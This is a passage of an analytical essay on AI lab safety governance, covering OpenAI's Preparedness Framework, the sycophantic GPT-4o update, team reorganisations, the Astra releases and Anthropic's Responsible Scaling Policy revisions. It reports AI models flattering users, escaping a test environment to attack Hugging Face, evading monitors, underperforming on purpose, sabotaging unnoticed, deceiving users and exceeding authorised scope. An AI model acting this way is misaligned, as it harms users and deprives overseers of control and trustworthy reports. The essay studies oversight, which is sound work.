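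OpenAI can also avoid parts of the process by classifying a model as less advanced. On 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a model, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". CyberScoop reported that when security researchers raised concerns about the model, OpenAI pointed out that the framework covers releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. Limiting the framework this way is a reasonable way to concentrate effort, and a missing system card does not prove that nobody tested the model. But a company has to know roughly what a model can do before it can decide that the model needs no full assessment. In unclear cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies, which is one of the few decisions the text leaves to it.

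### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. It praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against several favourable results. The company launched the update and later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

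The favourable numbers were partly a result of the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the update in part on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward a chatbot that agrees with them. For the same reason, a trial that measured whether users liked the update was likely to favour a flattering model. As on the evening before the Challenger launch, the people who were worried could not express their worry in the form required for a decision.

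Flattery falls far below the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths, so this case fell to OpenAI's ordinary launch review and did not test the Safety Advisory Group. It is still one of the clearest examples of advice failing, because OpenAI itself described how its advisers partly detected the problem and why it went ahead anyway.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and add tests for flattery. Formally, this moved behavioural problems from the advisory model to the compliance model. Testing for flattery is the easier part, because OpenAI now knows what to look for. The next odd behaviour will probably reach reviewers as another vague impression, and someone will have to decide whether "slightly off"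 is enough to block a launch despite good metrics.

### Teams that closed or moved

An advisory group depends on the people who run the tests and write the reports. Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganized the teams that did its long-term safety work.

| Team | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Keeping AI systems smarter than people under control | Dissolved in May 2024, after both leaders resigned |
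| AGI Readiness | Preparing for the risks of artificial general intelligence | Dissolved in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its stated mission | Disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks and designing protections | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |

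OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. The team never received that computing power, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher as saying that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. The researcher's count depends on whose work is considered safety work.

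Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, said he resigned partly because of limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's new chief economist took over part of the team's work, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had invited the staff to look for other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left.

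The Preparedness team matters most to the advisory group because the 2023 framework made it responsible for the tests and for a monthly report to the group, leadership and the board. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024, and the second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in early 2025 to work on health care. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another former employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

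In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic to run its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team about five months later and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff on existing teams. Scandinaro moved to research on AI systems that improve themselves. The report came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

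*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (TNW, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people lead the different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that it had distributed preparedness work across several teams, so the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests.

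The framework doesn't name the advisory group's members, but OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had chaired the group for two months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Agarwal left the company in July 2026. The role is meant to rotate, so someone else may already have taken over by then.

### Integration and independence

OpenAI argues that its reorganisations bring safety work closer to the people who build models. In July 2026 it merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the same month. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Gizmodo noted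 that Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, had resigned four days before news of Heidecke's departure.

Some of the earlier evidence supports Chen. Ethics staff elsewhere had more influence when teams consulted them early, and leading privacy officers placed staff inside business units. Colleagues can also hand problems to a separate safety team and then forget them. A specialist in biological risk who works beside the model's developers may find a fault months earlier and know how to fix it.

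Those privacy staff, however, answered to a powerful privacy chief. At OpenAI the head of safety now reports to an executive who also oversees research. If a test shows a model needs another two months of work, that executive has to weigh the finding against the research schedule before anyone more senior sees it. The Columbia board wanted to protect NASA's safety engineers from this conflict.

The drawbacks of integrating safety work into development depend on which part of the work a company integrates. People designing safeguards benefit from being close to development, but those judging whether the safeguards are good enough benefit from distance, and OpenAI has little of it below the board. People in the merged organisation supply much of the evidence, a group appointed by leadership assesses it, and leadership decides. All of them may be conscientious, but none can object without some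 risk to their position. Moving the specialists into development teams would be safer if the people who assess their reports answered to the board's committee, or at least sent each recommendation to the committee and Altman at the same time, as the 2023 process required.

In August 2026, after the merger, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability. This is evidence against the claim that only a separate team can get a company to hold back, but when TNW reported on the changes that month, OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

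## OpenAI's Astra models, the training pause and the cancelled release

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, delayed its most capable model and cancelled the launch of that model's successor. Few AI companies have publicly held back this much work. These events began with an accident that OpenAI's safety rules had done little to prevent.

### An accident during a test

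In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. The break-in happened during a test of the models' hacking ability, when no launch was under way.

Neither an advisory nor a compulsory launch review could have caught this, because it happened during internal testing. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattacks, and under its Preparedness Framework that rating required safeguards only before release. The rules therefore mainly addressed what the public might do with the model, and much less what could go wrong while staff tested it. Advisers could have caught the problem only if they had heard about the test and suspected that it was dangerous. But a test of dangerous abilities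 looks like safety work, so few people would think to ask for a safety opinion on it.

OpenAI had protected its public products better than its own experiments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had been monitoring the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. This suggests that the hacking test was not monitored, though OpenAI did not say so in that post.

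The behaviour was probably easy to detect. After the incident, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the same hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials. Such a test is much easier to design once an accident has shown what to look for. Still, finding a fault that appears in more than half of trials requires only an ordinarily perceptive reviewer whose job includes asking what a test might do to people outside the company.

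### Two reasons to stop

OpenAI's first response, which was unrelated to any capability threshold, was to immediately stop runs in its research clusters in which an advanced model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it intended to release.

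The second reason came from the framework. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

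Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Those concerns were only part of the reason for the slowdown. In its 18 August post, OpenAI gave both the accident and the Astra results as reasons, but on 1 September it linked the two-week training pause to the accident.

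| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned training run, for a future version of Astra | Both | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | The possible Critical rating | As each piece of work met the controls |

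The threshold deserves less credit for the pause than it seems to, because OpenAI was already tightening security when the Astra results arrived, and nobody can know how it would have reacted otherwise. But the threshold did define in advance what kind of result should worry the company, and OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI also told the public within a day, which made it harder for the company to reconsider quietly.

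OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance but not the safeguards it required, and had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had them. It worked out the safeguards in August while continuing smaller-scale training and testing. Whether it kept its promise depends on when Astra became Critical. If that was on 1 September, when OpenAI formally gave Astra the rating, the safeguards already existed and no halt was required. If it was on 7 August, the date of the earlier finding, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra but stopped only part of it.

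A partial halt is defensible because staff need to run a model to find out how dangerous it is, and OpenAI moved safety work into the more secure environments first. But the company controls when its promise takes effect if it chooses the date of the rating. A stricter rule would start the halt as soon as the company cannot rule out a Critical rating and list the safety work that may continue.

The August changes also gave more people the power to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research receive an alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt is therefore supposed to stop the work, which it failed to do on the evening before the Challenger launch. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power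 used by the work it covers, which suggests that the procedure is not purely symbolic.

### The release of a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the post announcing the rating, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

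The outside critique of the 2025 framework had objected to the word "sufficiently", and the release shows why the word matters. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. The requests were chosen to be difficult, but about one in twelve still got past the model, leaving the other safeguards to catch it. OpenAI did not give a pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether a score of 85% would have delayed the launch.

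But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When staff told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI took the trend seriously but stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for three dangerous abilities, and being hard to monitor is not one of them, so those thresholds gave OpenAI no reason to halt over this finding.

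Astra never attempted the kind of break-in that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56% of trials, but the favourable results had limits. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully how that test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also expanded its discussion of limitations, warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Whoever approved the release may already have known all this, but readers of the first version had less help in judging the results.

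OpenAI's public account of the release does not make clear who approved it. The company's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the Safety Advisory Group. Nor do its *Safety overview* (2026), which summarised the case for releasing Astra, or the system card's section on internal deployment. In each, the company describes its conclusions as what "we" believe or have determined.

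Presumably the group assessed the safeguards and leadership made the decision, as the framework requires. But readers of these accounts can't tell whether the group recommended the release, asked for more evidence or wanted narrower access, so they can't distinguish an override from unanimous agreement. OpenAI could have stated the group's recommendation in one sentence without disclosing anything useful to an attacker.

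The launch mattered a great deal to OpenAI's executives. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's process did better than Google's review of Bard, since it delayed parts of a flagship model's development and release for several weeks and led to stronger safeguards. There is not yet evidence that it could cancel such a model.

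### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

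Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked it to do without checking with them. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These faults would matter more in this model than in most, because OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

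The August finding was about Astra's hacking ability, measured against a level that OpenAI had defined in advance. The objection to GPT-6.1 was about how the model behaved. The framework has no High or Critical level for deception, so a reviewer who checked only those levels could have passed the model.

After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems such as deception. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the clearest public case of OpenAI keeping that promise. The testers of GPT-4o had only a feeling that something was slightly off, but by September 2026 OpenAI had evaluations for the behaviour that worried its staff, so the reviewers of GPT-6.1 could show that the new model was worse.

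It isn't clear how much discretion was involved in the decision. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, which suggests a fixed pass mark. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests instead that OpenAI judged the decline too large to accept. If OpenAI had a written limit, the compliance model worked as intended. If it had no such limit, it relied on its experts' judgement, and different executives might have decided differently on the same results.

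One of the main difficulties in setting safety standards for AI is that nobody has agreed how often a model may deceive its users. A company can avoid this problem by requiring each version to deceive them no more often than the last. The rule works only if the company applies it strictly. If it tolerates a 10% increase each time because the change looks small, the rate of deception will almost double after seven releases, although no single review will have approved a large increase. NASA's engineers accepted worsening O-ring damage in much the same way.

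OpenAI also had only a moderate amount to lose by cancelling GPT-6.1. Customers had been able to use GPT-6 Astra since early September, so they lost an improvement rather than a product they relied on. An improved version is also easier to give up than a product the whole company has been waiting for. The decision was still not trivial, because GPT-6.1 was due to go into both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

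OpenAI's head of safety systems, whose superior oversees both safety and research, publicly defended cancelling the launch. This counts against the strongest version of the criticism that merging the two organisations would make safety staff give way to the launch schedule. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said who first proposed the cancellation and whether anyone senior had resisted it.

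A company can cancel a model's release and still use the model internally. According to Ray, Jain said that OpenAI wanted to develop its models safely whether it kept them internal or released them to customers. Since the Hugging Face incident in July, the company has required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use them. New models then go through a period of restricted internal use. Both requirements apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

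### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after the cancellation became public, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

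Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerged, and that it sprinted from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he saw the problem as the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

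Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" that keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster at nuclear power plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He wrote that AI companies did not know how to work this way, "but other people do".

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also told Bloomberg it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

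The August pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 support OpenAI's reply by showing that the company sometimes stops. Robinson's complaint, however, was mainly about how it works the rest of the time, and stopping in an emergency doesn't rule out moving too fast otherwise. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about three weeks later, while it was preparing GPT-6.1 for October.

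The July accident gives some support to Robinson's diagnosis of the culture, but it also shows that no rule required OpenAI to use its production safeguards in that test. A more cautious company might have used them anyway, since they already existed and the test was of a model's ability to break into computers. OpenAI now designs its research systems so that compromising one part is not enough to give a model internet access. This is close to the redundancy Robinson asked for, though OpenAI adopted it after an accident, which is the pattern he was criticising.

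Redundancy also works less well if the same cause can defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a system has three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 involves a trick that defeats all of them, the risk is about 1,000 times higher. Engineers at a nuclear plant have to plan for shared causes such as floods and power cuts, and AI developers may similarly have to plan for a model that recognises its safeguards and works around them. This concern is not only theoretical, because Astra can evade its monitors when told to.

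Slow planning has limits too. NASA planned its shuttle flights carefully, reviewed them at four levels and still lost two crews. Robinson himself warned that AI's abilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make it act according to human goals. If he is right, delaying a launch will help only if the company uses the time to learn more, and some of the research it needs may take years. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful as an argument for delaying the most dangerous systems than as a set of procedures to copy.

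Robinson oversaw the documents in which OpenAI justified its launches, so he would know how much time the work got and how often it was rushed. He was not a neutral witness, because he had already decided that the company was wrong when he resigned in protest, but he had also given up his job and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. His essay is good evidence that a company can produce a complete set of safety reports while the person responsible for them has serious doubts.

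### Holding back alone

By October some of OpenAI's leaders were also arguing for restraint. Willison (2026) quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Constantin reported that Sam Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the whole industry to slow down.

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses in time and customers, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. If its rivals carry on, it may lose its lead to a less careful developer and reduce the danger very little. Reviewers who recommend a long delay will then face this objection however good their evidence is. An industry-wide slowdown would address this problem, which no internal review can solve. OpenAI's framework already allows for the pressure from competitors in its clause on rivals'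 unsafe releases.

OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", but it released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. The events of 2026 therefore do not show that a short pause is ruinous. The competitive argument is stronger against a pause of many months, which a company might need if it found a fault it did not know how to fix.

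The argument is also convenient for a company that would prefer not to stop. Pachocki wrote that society would need powerful AI to defend itself against attacks and rogue agents, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Any lab can say that it would gladly wait if the others did. One test of its sincerity is what it will do without an agreement, and in particular which results would make it stop alone. OpenAI has shown that it will stop alone for a few weeks. An agreement on a longer pause would need common tests and some way for each company to check that its competitors had also stopped, because it would have little reason to trust their promises alone.

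## Anthropic's self-imposed rules and their revision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own. No regulator required the policy, in which Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic can rewrite the policy itself, which Meta cannot do with the privacy order it works under, and had issued nine versions by July 2026.

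### The rules in 2024 and 2025

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 was the baseline. The ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model. The ASL-3 security standard required safeguards that could stop criminals, terrorists and most other thieves from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed four abilities that required stronger safeguards than ASL-2.

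| What the model can do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| Substantially help a state's expert weapons team | ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risk from a model pursuing its own goals is acceptable |
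| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, probably with a similar written case |

Anthropic defined the last threshold by growth in effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It estimated that this measure had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

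Staff had to test a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one they had tested, or after six months of improvements. They then had to show that it was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold, which meant more safeguards.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect some of Anthropic's directors. Neither the board nor the Trust had to approve a release.

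The officer also interpreted the policy, checked major contracts against it and received reports of breaches. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over the job from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Both are co-founders, so the person with the power to refuse a model also had a large stake in the company's research. The officer was therefore less independent than the Columbia board wanted NASA's safety engineers to be.

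If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the two executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same protection. Without such measures, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, let leadership accept whatever risk remained.

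Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer could go to a board member. Anthropic promised to protect people who reported breaches and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Amodei and the officer could also propose changes to the policy. The board had to approve any change but only had to consult the Trust. According to a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, much as OpenAI's framework allows.

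### Four missed requirements

After a year under the policy, Anthropic checked whether it had followed its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four shortcomings:

- It had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step.
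- Tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin below a threshold.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) concluded that all four cases posed minimal risk and that the company needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. Anthropic changed the policy in three of the four cases. For example, it extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed safety margin with a general requirement to forecast how models would improve.

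Written rules, such as testing deadlines, made the lapses visible, but concluding that they did not matter took judgement. Anthropic had a sensible reason to extend the interval between tests, because the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests. But changing a requirement after missing it can be a step in the normalization of deviance. The third lapse was potentially the most serious, because a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe.

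*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the October 2024 revision covered only security against thieves, whereas the old policy had been about containment, including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's control.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic had reason to upgrade because it could not show that the model was far enough below the first weapons threshold, even though it had not determined that the model needed the safeguards. They included classifiers, AI filters that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones.

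Anthropic made this decision because of a rule in its policy. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, the company could have released it under ASL-2. The rule had also led Anthropic to start building the safeguards months earlier, before any model required them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By the time Opus 4 was ready, applying the ASL-3 safeguards no longer meant a long delay.

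The release also showed how easily Anthropic could adjust the standard it had to meet. On 14 May, about a week before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker was more likely to trick a released model into helping with a weapon than to steal the weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. That reasoning may be right, but loosening the standard days before having to meet it still invites suspicion.

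Two months before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader agreed that Anthropic had changed an initial commitment but asked whether the change technically broke it, since a company that can amend its own commitments can change one instead of breaking it.

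The safeguards also did not cover everything they should have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapons classifiers on its contractors' conversations with the models. This was a simple case of decoupling, although contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public. Anthropic had promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but to check whether it had followed its main procedures, not what they achieved.

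### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, though no threshold triggered the restriction. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

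Neither the 2025 policy nor the version in force in April 2026 had a cyber threshold, so this decision was a matter of judgement. The 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a subject for further study and mentioned restricted access as something to consider.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic more than its decision on Opus 4, which customers could still buy. This is good evidence for trusting experts to act on a danger that the written rules do not cover. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision, and they had no written standard for judging when the restriction should end. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

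### The February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow the industry recommendations but does not commit to doing so alone.

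| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict the model and pause further training | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required once a model crosses a threshold | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the weapons thresholds | Not in the thresholds |
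| Sabotage by an AI model | No separate threshold | A separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries when a model is released | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | Advice from experts and a yearly check of procedures | Also a published review of the Risk Report, in some cases |
| Relying on rivals' behaviour | Allowed by a footnote | The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role |

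Anthropic's duty to delay covers models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. It applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a good case for its safety. Neither condition holds in a close race against even one careless competitor, so the policy no longer obliges executives to stop when they would be under the most pressure to continue.

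Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a minimum. It also strengthened its oversight of decisions that rely on rivals' behaviour. Previously, the board and the Trust only had to be told about a release. The outside review is required only if a report covers a model that could double the pace of progress and Anthropic has removed information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

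The revision also removed the threshold for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Removing the threshold changed little in practice, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage. But outsiders no longer had a specific threshold against which to judge the company.

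### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

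Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, because an impossible rule tends to lead either to an open breach or to symbolic compliance, where an official definition hides the breach. Admitting that the rule no longer applies is more honest than either.

More broadly, Anthropic made the familiar argument against pausing alone and added that careful developers who fall behind lose the ability to do safety research. This justifies continuing only if Anthropic reduces the danger more by staying at the front than it adds by speeding up the race. Reasonable people disagree about whether it does, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in continuing.

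Critics can reply that a promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would hurt the company. If a company makes the promise while the thresholds are distant and withdraws it as they approach, the public has relied on a restraint that was never going to take effect. Employees and policymakers may also have trusted Anthropic partly because of the original promise.

A rule still has some force even if its author can rewrite it. It sets the default, gives engineers a reason to build safeguards early, and obliges executives to explain any change in public and persuade the board. A company will tend to keep such a rule as long as following it is less burdensome than changing it. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. The company followed ASL-3, which was manageable by its own account, with small amendments, and abandoned the requirements it expected to be very burdensome or impossible to meet.

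Anthropic's self-imposed rules would be worth more if they were harder to change. Anthropic could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to loosen a rule, or apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Neither would stop a determined company, but the second would make it decide before it knew which model would benefit. State and EU laws now add some outside pressure to follow published frameworks.

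Since February, Anthropic has strengthened some of the policy's commitments and weakened others. It gave the Trust power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. It also wrote in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover. But while the July version still promises internal feedback on each Risk Report, it no longer requires that feedback to come from "separate internal reviewers." In February, Anthropic had also promised the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. The July version guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a slightly redacted one.

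The first test of outside review was encouraging because Anthropic gave confidential material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR published an unfavourable verdict. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report. This finding does not prove that the risk was high, and METR could not stop a release.

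### The 186-page report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than its best public model and that it did not plan to release. In the same report, it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapons filters.

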